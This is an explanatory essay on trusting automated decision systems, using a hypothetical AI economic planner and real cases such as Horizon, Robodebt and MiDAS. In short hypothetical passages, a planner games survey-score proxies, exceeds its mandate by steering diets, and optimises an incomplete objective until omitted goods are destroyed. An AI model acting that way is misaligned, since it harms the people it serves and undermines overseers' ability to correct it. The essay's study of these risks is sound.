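# Trust in automated decision systems: checking the objectives and reasoning of an AI that governs an economy

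## An AI that runs an economy, and the claims to be checked

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions an official, a manager or a market would otherwise make, such as who receives a benefit, who gets a loan or what something costs. Some apply rules that people wrote, while others apply patterns learned from data. People who live under such a system have reason to ask whether it aims at the right thing and reasons soundly, and whether it will continue to. The extreme case is an AI that runs a whole economy. No such system exists, but *Max* (Edward Parson, 2020) describes how one could work, in enough detail to show what a society would have to check before relying on it.

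### Three versions of Max

Parson, who teaches environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked whether an AI could do better than markets at deciding what an economy produces and who gets it. Critics of central planning had long argued that no planning office could gather and process the necessary information. Parson assumed away the processing problem by imagining an AI, Max, that can do any computation the job requires, for billions of people and a comparable number of goods, at no cost. He did not assume that Max has the data, which he called "the weakest and most troublesome link" in the scheme. The setting otherwise resembles the present, in that people choose what to buy, goods are scarce, and firms exist and still employ many people. These assumptions leave open what Max would control.

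Quantity Max works like a Soviet planning office, assigning every firm its inputs and its output quota, except that its figures always match. Parson rejects it because a factory manager can meet the quota while lowering quality, skimming off materials, mistreating staff or dumping waste. Managers can do this because they have information that Max lacks and some freedom in using it. Economists call this an agency problem, in which one party acts for another but has interests of its own. Faster computers do not remove it, and tighter instructions would reduce it only by taking away the discretion that was the reason for having human managers.

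Price Max sets the price of everything in commerce, wages included, and leaves firms to decide how to respond. A manager who finds a cheaper input or a better process keeps part of the gain, so managers now have a selfish reason to be efficient. The weakness is that, to set prices, Max needs data on what resources exist, what else they could be used for, how firms can turn them into goods and what consumers want. Markets already reveal much of this through offers and refusals. Price Max would put immense effort into collecting data and, for many goods, arrive at roughly the existing market price.

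Pigovian Max lets buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, then adds a tax or subsidy so that the final price reflects the effects on everyone else. These effects, called externalities, can be negative, like smoke from a factory, or positive, like the protection a vaccinated person gives the neighbours. The name comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities for the harm they do to third parties. Max also taxes away rents, the profits a firm earns only because it faces too little competition.

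Parson prefers this version because most of its information comes from the market, production and consumption stay voluntary, and it still corrects market failures. It resembles a sales tax, which liberal states already levy. He concedes that traders who know an adjustment is coming may rig the initial price or bargain less hard, and that some may walk away from a deal because they did not foresee the subsidy. Max would then have to test some market prices by computing them independently, which brings back part of Price Max's burden. Even so, his preference looks right. This version also helps outsiders check the system, because the market price and the adjustment appear side by side, so they can see what the AI added.

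### From data to a tax

Pigovian Max (the planner) takes in the price and terms of each sale. It also needs sensor readings, accounts and machine records from firms; scientific findings on how production affects health, water and climate; and evidence from behaviour and surveys on how much people mind those effects. The law would presumably require firms to disclose the information they hold. Parson expects this requirement to work better for equipment readings than for anything a person has to observe and report.

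The planner uses these data to estimate how each sale affects people outside it, and looks for the price adjustment that accounts for those effects. Measuring the current harm is not enough to set a tax, because the tax changes the behaviour that causes the harm. Suppose fuel costs €1.50 a litre, drivers buy 100 million litres a month, and the last of those litres does €0.80 of harm. A tax of €0.80 might cut sales to 60 million litres, and at that level the last litre might do only €0.48 of harm, so the tax would be too high. If sales change linearly with the tax, and the harm from the last litre changes linearly with sales, the tax equals that harm at about €0.57, with sales of about 71 million litres.

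To find that figure, the planner needs a world model, a mathematical description of how its actions change its surroundings. In this case, the model describes how drivers respond to prices and how harm depends on how much fuel they burn. To weigh harm to some people against gains to others, the planner may also need a social welfare function, a rule that turns the situations of all individuals into one score. Sudden changes also do damage, so a large tax may have to rise in steps.

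The planner sets a tax or subsidy on a particular sale, which the buyer and seller see on a phone or shelf display before they commit. It could apply one adjustment to all similar sales or compute a separate one for every pair of buyer and seller. Separate adjustments would let it charge poor buyers less, but Parson warns that it could also use them to penalise people for their religious beliefs or private habits. Separate adjustments would also make errors harder to spot, since shoppers couldn't find them by comparing receipts with a neighbour.

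### Narrower systems in 2026

Systems with a small share of the planner's authority already exist. Welfare offices use software to pick out benefit claims for investigation, lenders accept or refuse applicants by credit score, and airlines let algorithms set fares. Parson points to large firms such as Amazon, which direct whole supply chains by algorithm, and to the index funds and trading programs that already allocate capital. In Albania, an AI called Diella has a minister's title but, as of late 2026, no established power to award public contracts. Prime minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, until then a chatbot on the state's e-Albania portal, in September 2025 and declared that it would manage and award all public tenders, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. A year later, the head of the country's procurement agency described the project as still in development, with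 its technical specifications barely complete, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). According to the government's own account, in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, work on the new procurement system is about to begin, and people will still make the decisions. Rama has also given up the idea of a process that runs entirely inside Diella, and said in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that anyone with concerns will be able to check it manually.

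### What checking means

The planner's objective is what its choices aim at, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If its taxes consistently reduce harm to health, even when this lowers output, then protecting health is part of its objective. Favouring one region's industry is also part of the objective if the taxes consistently do so, whatever the founding statute provides. The planner's objective can therefore differ from the one the legislature intended.

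A specification is a written, usually mathematical, statement of what a system must or must not do. One line of the planner's specification might be that no change in its adjustments may raise the price of bread by more than 5 percent in any month. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, for instance by proving that the program can never cause a larger increase. Validation means checking that the specification reflects what people need. The bread rule meets those needs poorly because it allows a 5 percent rise every month, and twelve such rises multiply the price by 1.05 to the twelfth power, or about 1.80. A planner could therefore pass verification and still make bread about 80 percent more expensive within a year.

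A guarantee is a statement that a property holds, with certainty or with a stated probability, if certain assumptions hold. Every guarantee depends on assumptions, even when its makers don't state them. For example, a guarantee about bread prices might be that if bakeries report the prices they actually charge, and the program runs as written, then no adjustment raises the price by more than 5 percent in a month. If a bakery reports €4 for a loaf that it sells for €2, a tax increase of 20 cents is 5 percent of the reported price but 10 percent of the real one, so the customer's price can rise by more than the limit even though the proof is correct.

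Probabilistic guarantees are conditional in the same way. Testers might conclude with 99 percent confidence that fewer than one adjustment in a thousand is wrong by more than ten cents, if next month's sales resemble the ones they sampled. A new product or a sudden shortage can break that condition even if the statistics are correct. Anyone who relies on a guarantee needs separate evidence that its conditions hold. That evidence usually comes from outside the mathematics, for example from inspecting bakeries or watching how sales change.

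In an audit, someone other than a system's maker examines the system or its operator against stated criteria. Auditors of the planner might draw 10,000 sales at random, recompute each adjustment and count the mismatches. They might also examine the operator, checking which employees can alter the program and whether the records show that anyone did.

### Five claims behind trust in the planner

Parson warns that anyone who could tilt Max's decisions even slightly would hold unprecedented power, and that the machine's appearance of neutrality might hide it. He would limit the political choices to a few broad settings that voters can understand, which leaves little room for favours to particular firms. But he admits that many technical and opaque steps lie between those settings and an actual tax, and the only safeguards he offers for those steps are vigilance, transparency and a right of recourse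 for people harmed by the decisions. A society that wanted more than this would need evidence for five separate claims, any of which could be false even if the other four were true.

1. The objective that society sets for the planner is the right one. Suppose the legislature counts only harm to its own residents. A smelter near the border, whose smoke drifts abroad, then pays no tax on that smoke. The planner has done exactly what the legislature asked, with a good model and under honest auditors, and the neighbours across the border still breathe the smoke.

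2. The planner's model of the economy is adequate. Suppose the model rests on years in which fuel taxes moved by a few cents, and a rise of fifty cents sends drivers to smugglers. The planner aims at less pollution, as it should, and the auditors reported accurately what their tests found. The pollution stays where it was, because the model contained no black market.

3. The planner pursues that objective and no other. Suppose its developers trained it with survey scores as a stand-in for people's welfare. It might come to aim at the scores themselves, and subsidise small luxuries in the weeks before each survey. Its model predicts the effect on the answers correctly, and the legislature chose a sound objective, but the planner's choices serve a different one.

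4. The system now running is the one that the auditors examined. Suppose the operator installs a new version the night after the audit. By luck the new version is just as good, with the same objective and an equally adequate model, and no price goes wrong. Yet the auditors' proofs and test results all concern a program that nobody runs any more.

5. The people who vouch for the planner are credible. Suppose an audit firm with a stake in the fuel trade inspects the running program only long enough to identify it, and signs a favourable report without doing the tests. The planner happens to be sound. A citizen who has nothing but the report knows no more about that than before.

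Of these failures, a wrong objective, a poor model or an unintended aim makes the planner itself do harm, which may eventually appear in the economy. An unexamined update or a dishonest auditor can leave prices unchanged, but it also leaves people without good reason to rely on them. People may keep relying on them because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

AKSHI, the Albanian state agency that built and operates Diella, is under criminal investigation, ABC Color reports. Prosecutors allege that officials there rigged tenders for a criminal group, supposedly in return for bribes, and the agency's director is under house arrest. Nothing so far indicates that anyone used Diella's platform for this. The software may work as its makers intended, but Albanians who want to know whether it does would have to take the word of an agency whose officials are accused of the offence Diella was supposed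 to prevent.

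## Why trust in automated decisions needs evidence

Every day, people take the word of banks, hospitals and tax offices that their software works. This is a kind of trust, and it sometimes rests on good grounds and sometimes only on a general belief in computers. Most of the vocabulary for telling these apart comes from philosophers who were writing about people.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

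Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his routine and not on any concern for them. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will. People who trust someone leave him able to harm them and are confident that he won't. She also describes trust as a three-part relation, in which one person entrusts another with a particular thing and allows them some discretion in looking after it. For example, a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even if he means well.

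Software has no good will, so on this account people can rely on it but not trust it, and any good will they trust in belongs to those who build and run it. The rest of Baier's analysis applies well to the planner. Citizens would give the planner something they care about and discretion over how to look after it, and the planner could hurt them. If the legislature told it to correct prices for pollution and it also began to steer people's diets, it would have exceeded its discretion as the babysitter did, even if the diets improved.

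Onora O'Neill argued in a talk at the Houses of Parliament, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, that trust is a response, and that people first have to judge trustworthiness, which for her means competence, honesty and reliability. More trust is therefore not an improvement in itself, although politicians and company directors often say they want to rebuild it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) applies the distinction to AI by treating trustworthiness as a property of the system and trust as an attitude of the user, so a user can distrust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one.

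*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines trust in an AI model as accepting some vulnerability to it in the expectation that a contract, written or implied, will hold. The contract for a fraud detector might be that it flags only claims containing false statements. Trust is warranted when it rests on evidence of the property people are relying on, and when they would withdraw it if that evidence failed. The evidence can come from examining how the system reasons or from observing how it behaves. This suggests testing whether people's confidence in the fraud detector would ever change if the detector became much worse. If it would not, their confidence is unwarranted even while the detector works well.

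### Four grounds for faith in technology

Few people who accept an automated decision have evidence of that kind. They are more likely to reason that computers do not make mistakes and have no interests of their own, that earlier technology proved reliable, and that experts built the system. These reasons are understandable, since a calculator does add better than a clerk and cannot be bribed. But all four apply to a bad system as easily as to a good one, so they fail the test above, and governments that relied on them have done serious harm.

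### Computers do not make mistakes: Horizon

The Post Office, a company owned by the British state, introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. The subpostmasters who ran local branches entered their sales and cash, Horizon calculated how much the branch should hold, and the Post Office demanded that they pay for any shortfall. Some shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015, a screen froze while a clerk at a branch served from Dalmellington, in Scotland, was recording £8,000 in cash. The clerk kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the same cash four times and showed the branch as £24,000 short.

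Courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives a reported figure of more than 900 from 1999 to 2015, probably because it includes cases that other authorities prosecuted. The firm counts only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The rise from about eight convictions a year to more than fifty should have suggested that something other than subpostmasters' honesty had changed.

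Subpostmasters did object. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for them, recalled that Seema Misra was eight weeks pregnant when she went to prison. In the same debate, Lord Beamish described June Tooby, who had used Capture, an earlier Post Office system. She defended herself and told the judge that the computer was wrong and why, but he dismissed her reasons without considering them. Harold Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, describes the intuition at work here, which is that computers are so impressive that they must be reliable, and that questioning them in court seems a waste of time.

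Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office knew of bugs in Horizon that no subpostmaster could have noticed at the counter, but did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting. Computer Weekly first exposed the problems in May 2009, according to its article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The High Court found Horizon unreliable only in 2019, after the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the subpostmasters' case.

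English law had also made the prosecutor's work easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer was operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997. The Post Office also argued for repeal, and Parliament repealed it. The courts then relied on a common law presumption about mechanical instruments, such as traffic lights and speedometers, and presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The barrister Paul Marshall argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that operators cause most computer errors and can see most of them. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant may rebut the presumption but is unlikely to have the evidence to do so without access to the system.

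People dispute how much the legal presumption that computers are reliable contributed to the subpostmasters' convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case in which anyone quoted the presumption against a subpostmaster. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. A different rule would not have stopped a prosecutor willing to hide faults. But if the Post Office had had to prove that its Horizon computer system worked, the system's fault records would have been relevant from the first trial, and the accused would not have had to guess that they existed.

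Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption, then withdrew it because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot reading from the minister's letter on other countries, which said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He observed that those countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers, but also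 discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly in force since 5 October, leave the part on hearsay evidence unchanged, and the presumption still stands.

Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in May 2024. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

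### Computers have no interests: the Dutch childcare benefits

No one has shown that Horizon's code favoured anybody, but the Post Office had plenty of reasons to believe its output. The same difference between a program and its operator appears in the Netherlands, where the tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a risk model that learned from past cases to score applications for the likelihood of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores.

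Amnesty International explained in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. People had built a suspicion of foreigners into the model's design, and the model applied it to every application it scored. The officials who checked applications received a score without the reasons for it, so they could not easily tell whether it reflected something suspicious in the form or the applicant's nationality.

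Most of the damage came from how the authority then applied the law. It read the law as all or nothing, so a family could lose its allowance for the whole year over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and some parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros. This went on from the mid-2000s until 2019. An early official estimate was 26,000 affected parents, and the state has since recognised many more. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the strict reading until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021. The model was not to blame for all of this, since officials had pursued some groups of parents without it, but the fact that it had no interests of its own did not protect parents either.

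### Earlier technology proved reliable: Robodebt

For years, Australia's welfare agency had compared the income that benefit recipients reported with their tax records. When the two didn't match, an official looked into the case, for instance by asking an employer for pay records. This method was slow but fairly dependable. The scheme that became known as Robodebt, which began as a trial in 2015 and expanded in 2016, kept the comparison but dropped most of the investigation. It was also a budget measure, which the government expected to save more than a billion Australian dollars.

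Benefits depend on fortnightly income, but tax records show annual income. Robodebt spread the annual figure evenly across 26 fortnights. A student might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next 13, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight she received benefits. Unless she could explain the discrepancy, often with payslips several years old, the agency treated the average as her actual income and sent her a debt notice.

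According to the Federal Court, which approved a settlement in 2021, the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion in this way from about 433,000 people. Lawyers in the responsible department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals reached the same conclusion in individual cases. The agency did not appeal or change its method, and other recipients could not cite the decisions because the tribunal did not publish them. The government did not stop raising debts based solely on averages until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

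The old procedure's good record depended partly on the official who made the enquiries. After the government removed that official, people could not use the record to predict how the new procedure would perform.

### Experts built it: MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Contractors had built it for about US$47 million. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claims and employers' records, in part by spreading a worker's wages evenly over a quarter, which is Robodebt's error on a smaller scale. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, or chose an answer that the program counted as an admission, MiDAS could enter a finding of fraud without an official reviewing the case.

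Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped opening when their benefits ended. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state seized a tax refund or part of their wages, often after the deadline to appeal had passed. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, on top of repayment. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS made 40,195 findings of fraud without human involvement. The state later found that 85 percent of them, roughly 34,000, were wrong (Robert Charette, *IEEE Spectrum*, 2018).

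The contractors may have been good at building databases, but that doesn't mean they knew whether an unanswered online form is a sign of fraud. The agency could have checked this by testing the program on old cases whose outcomes it already knew. The fact that experts built a system is some evidence when those experts have measured the property in question and have no stake in the answer.

### The official who checks the computer

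Officials were involved at some stage in another 22,589 findings of fraud in Michigan, and the review found that 44 percent of these, nearly 10,000, were wrong. That is about half the error rate of the findings made without an official, but the two sets of cases may have differed, so the officials may not be the reason for the lower rate. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer's output when other available evidence contradicts it or when the computer has missed something, may partly explain why officials did not prevent the remaining errors.

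Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how an automated aid affects people's decisions in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flight task that involved tracking a target and responding to changes on a set of gauges. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced changes and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce a change, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, they followed it about 65 percent of the time. The students had little at stake, and professionals might do better.

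A randomised trial from 2025 gives some reason to doubt that trained people will reject an AI's bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All had recently taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to judge its advice. All could consult advice from ChatGPT and were free to reject it. One group saw the advice unaltered, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors added in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent on average and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so the results cannot show how much of the difference came from the harm done by bad advice and how much from the loss of good advice.

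### People also make mistakes

A defender of automation can accept all of this and answer that the alternative is a human official, who may be tired, prejudiced or badly informed. The best-known evidence for this reply is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. It studied how New York City judges decided whether defendants should wait for trial in jail or at home. The researchers used about 750,000 past cases to train an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court.

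Comparing the algorithm with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, though the courts assign them broadly similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because the courts had recorded what those defendants did next. The algorithm then picked the riskiest of them for jail until the overall jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and the researchers compared the results. In their policy simulation, the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 percent without more failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent. These are estimates from past data, and a judge may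 properly care about things other than attendance, but they are good evidence that this algorithm predicted better than these judges did.

People may refuse help from an automated system even when it would serve them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran five experiments in which participants could earn money from accurate forecasts, for example of how well applicants would do in business school, by betting on either a statistical model or human judgement, their own or someone else's. Participants who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it make errors, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had watched it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made a similar mistake.

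Distrust can be as badly founded as trust, and a single wrong decision is a poor reason to abandon an automated system. The right test is to compare how often the system and human decision-makers make mistakes on the same kind of case, and how bad those mistakes are. Human error alone is no reason to trust a system whose errors nobody has counted. Kleinberg and his colleagues could argue for their algorithm because they had tested it against recorded outcomes. The Australian government had no comparable figures for Robodebt, and the known failings of human caseworkers could not substitute for them.

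The number of people harmed depends on how many decisions are made as well as on the error rate. An official who wrongly accuses 5 percent of 1,000 claimants harms 50 people. A program that wrongly accuses 2 percent, but is cheap enough to run on 100,000 claimants, harms 2,000. Human mistakes also vary from one office to the next, so people may get a different answer if they ask someone else. But if the planner had the wrong figure for the harm done by diesel, it would misprice every litre in the country on the same day.

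## Choosing the objective

Putting a figure on the harm done by diesel takes both measurement and judgement. Doctors can estimate how many people the fumes will make ill, but no measurement can show how much those illnesses should count against cheaper transport, or whether an illness in fifty years should count as much as one today. Somebody has to answer both questions before the planner can set any tax.

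### Why a market needs no stated objective

Nobody wrote down an objective for the market in shoes. The standard economic defence of markets is that trade under perfect competition leads to a Pareto optimal state, in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Parson points out that this defence avoids two hard questions by assuming that people's purchases are evidence of what is good for them, and by never comparing one person's gain with another's loss. An economy in which one man owns all the grain and everyone else is starving can therefore be Pareto optimal, because feeding them would leave him with less grain.

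Markets still weigh people against each other, because people with more money have more influence over who gets what. Suppose a water company has one tanker left in a drought. If a golf club offers €2,000 for it and a village can raise only €500, the golf club gets the water. An official who adds up benefits in euros will reach the same result. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, objects to economic models that add up money like this, because they count an extra euro for a billionaire the same as one for a starving person. He also notes that one can work backwards from a society's policies to the weights on different people's interests that would justify them, and that these weights indicate whose interests have power.

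Parson thinks a planner with a very narrow job might also manage without a stated welfare function. It would correct only for missing information, monopoly profits and externalities, and divide the remaining gain from each sale between buyer and seller in a fixed proportion. This is less neutral than it looks, because a planner that values smoke by what the neighbours would pay to avoid it will tax smoke more heavily in a rich district than in a poor one, where people can pay less.

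A planner that deliberately treats poor buyers differently from rich ones needs an explicit social welfare function. Kasy writes this as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where V₁ is a number for how well the first person is doing, V₂ the second, and so on. Somebody has to decide whom to include, which might include foreigners, future generations or animals. Somebody also has to decide what V measures, which could be a person's legal rights, resources such as income and health, the options really open to them, or how far they get what they want.

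Parson would not base V on purchases alone, since people smoke, fail to save, and buy on impulse from firms that profit from impulses. He imagines a personal AI assistant that learns a person's considered interests and tells the planner only what bears on economic decisions. The planner could then raise the price of each additional drink in an evening and pay the proceeds into the drinker's pension. Parson sees a risk of paternalism, but thinks it is smaller because the planner can change only prices. This is less reassuring for poor drinkers, because a high enough price is much the same as a ban for them.

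### Four numbers

If social welfare is some kind of sum of individual welfare, Parson suggests, a society could come close to specifying it by choosing four numbers:

- aversion to inequality, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off;
- a discount rate, which reduces the weight of a benefit for every year it lies in the future;
- aversion to risk, which marks down an uncertain result compared with a certain one that has the same average;
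- the weight of non-material goods, such as clean air, compared with consumption.

The first number, η (eta), is the aversion to inequality. Suppose policy A gives two people 100 each, while policy B gives one of them 60 and the other 180. A common way to compare the policies is to assign each person's amount c a value of c^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of c when η is 1, and add up the values. A policy's "equally distributed equivalent" is the amount that would give the same sum if both people received it. For policy A, it is 100 whatever η is.

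| Aversion to inequality (η) | How to calculate B's equivalent | B's equivalent | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (60 + 180) / 2 | 120 | B |
| 1 | √(60 × 180) | 103.9 | B |
| 2 | 2 / (1/60 + 1/180) | 90 | A |

The preferred policy changes at an η of about 1.26, so a legislature that chose 1.2 would get policy B and one that chose 1.3 would get policy A. Few voters have an opinion on which of those values is right, but they may find it easier to think about what η implies for small gains. When η is 1, an extra euro for the person with 60 counts three times as much as one for the person with 180, and when η is 2 it counts nine times as much.

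The same arithmetic works for risk. If a coin toss decides whether everyone ends up with 60 or with 180, the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed 120, 103.9 or 90, depending on how much people dislike risk. Parson uses separate numbers for aversion to inequality and aversion to risk, and a person can reasonably hate inequality and still enjoy a bet.

The discount rate matters most when benefits arrive far in the future. Suppose a sea wall costs 300 now and prevents damage of 1,000 in 50 years. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the benefit is worth about 608 today (1,000 / 1.01^50), so the wall is worth building. At 4 percent, the benefit is worth about 141, so the wall is not worth building. The break-even rate is about 2.4 percent.

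These numbers also affect each other. Under a rule that goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey, the discount rate equals any preference for the present as such, plus η times the growth rate of consumption. People in a growing economy will be richer later, so a society averse to inequality has reason to give their gains less weight. With growth of 2 percent and no preference for the present, raising η from 1 to 2 raises the discount rate from 2 percent to 4 percent, and the sea wall no longer passes. A legislature that raised η to help today's poor could therefore cancel the wall without meaning to.

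Parson expects the weight of non-material goods to be the main control on the size of the economy, because production uses materials and energy. In the earlier fuel example, the right tax was about €0.57 a litre, with sales of 71 million litres a month. If the legislature doubled the weight it gives to clean air and health, it would count each litre as doing twice as much harm. The tax would then rise to about €0.89 a litre, and sales would fall to about 56 million litres a month.

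### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) tests a toy planner with different objectives. In the simulated economy, four or ten software agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Some are better at building than others. Each agent learns by trial and error to maximize the benefit it gets from its after-tax income, minus the effort of earning it. The planner, which can see the agents' trades but not their skills, learns in the same way. At the start of each of ten simulated years, it sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and it divides the revenue equally among the agents.

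The researchers tried two objectives. One was the agents' average utility, weighted toward those with low incomes, and the other was equality multiplied by productivity. They compared the resulting taxes with those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people's incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the AI set nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the larger simulation with four agents, it beat the formula by more than 8 percent on weighted utility and more than 12 percent on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were about 2 and 8.6 percent.

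These gains are weak evidence about real economies, since the agents are few and perfectly selfish. Of the two human-designed taxes, the Saez tax always scored higher than a simplified US federal income tax on weighted utility, but the federal tax often scored higher on equality times productivity. Even with complete data on this tiny economy, nobody could say which tax was better without first choosing an objective.

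In one setting, the AI set the highest tax rates for middle incomes and the lowest for the brackets just above and below. Zheng and colleagues could offer no intuitive explanation for the schedules it produced, and they called their results a first step that was not ready for real policy. A follow-up that used the same framework, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also warned against using its policies for actual policymaking.

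### What the objective leaves out

A legislature could choose all four numbers well and still forget something that people value. Part of the danger is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, hospitals that have to shorten their waiting lists may find reasons to take patients off them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete objective will do more harm than good.

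In one model, people care about several goods that compete for limited resources, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. For example, the designers of a system that recommends content online care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores for these four goods cannot add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective because those are easier to measure.

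Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and no score can fall below zero. The total is 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement, the total rises at first and peaks at 20, when all four scores are 5. But the system's own objective is only 10 at that point and can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. Its objective is then at its maximum of 14.1, while the total has fallen to its lowest point, also 14.1, which is below the 16 it started at.

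As long as any good omitted from the objective is above its minimum, the system can give up a little of it and use the resources to increase a good the objective includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted good is at its minimum. They also prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large if pushing any good too far, up or down, eventually becomes either impossible or not worth it, and if at least one omitted good can fall far enough.

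This model assumes that every good competes with every other and that the system optimises without limit. The planner would not fit it exactly. It can change prices but can't rearrange the world freely, and some goods left out of its objective would benefit from its work. A tax on soot, for example, probably helps songbirds even if the objective doesn't include them. The model still gives good reason to worry about omitted goods that do compete with what the planner counts. If the objective includes output and health but leaves out free time, the planner has a reason to make staying at home expensive.

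Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the system leave alone everything it was not told about, which is difficult when nobody has a list of those things. The other is to revise the objective regularly to cover the goods people currently care about most. They show that revision brings steady improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world little between revisions. The system also has to let people make the revisions. Another approach, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces through several earlier works, is to limit how hard a system optimises. In the example above, the designers would have done best to stop the system halfway.

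This is a reason to keep the planner's tax changes small and to require the legislature to review the objective again on a fixed date. A proof that the planner maximises its welfare function, if anyone could produce one, would not replace that review, because a system can perfectly maximise the wrong function, as the recommender in the example does.

### Disagreement and Arrow's theorem

So far "the legislature" has chosen the numbers as if it had one mind. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that groups cannot in general be relied on to do that. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and produce one ranking for the group. If there are at least two people and three options, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

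- it works whatever rankings people happen to have;
- the group's ranking covers all the options and is consistent, so that if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, X also ranks above Z;
- if everyone ranks X above Y, the group does too;
- how the group ranks X against Y depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of Z;
- no one person's preferences always decide the result.

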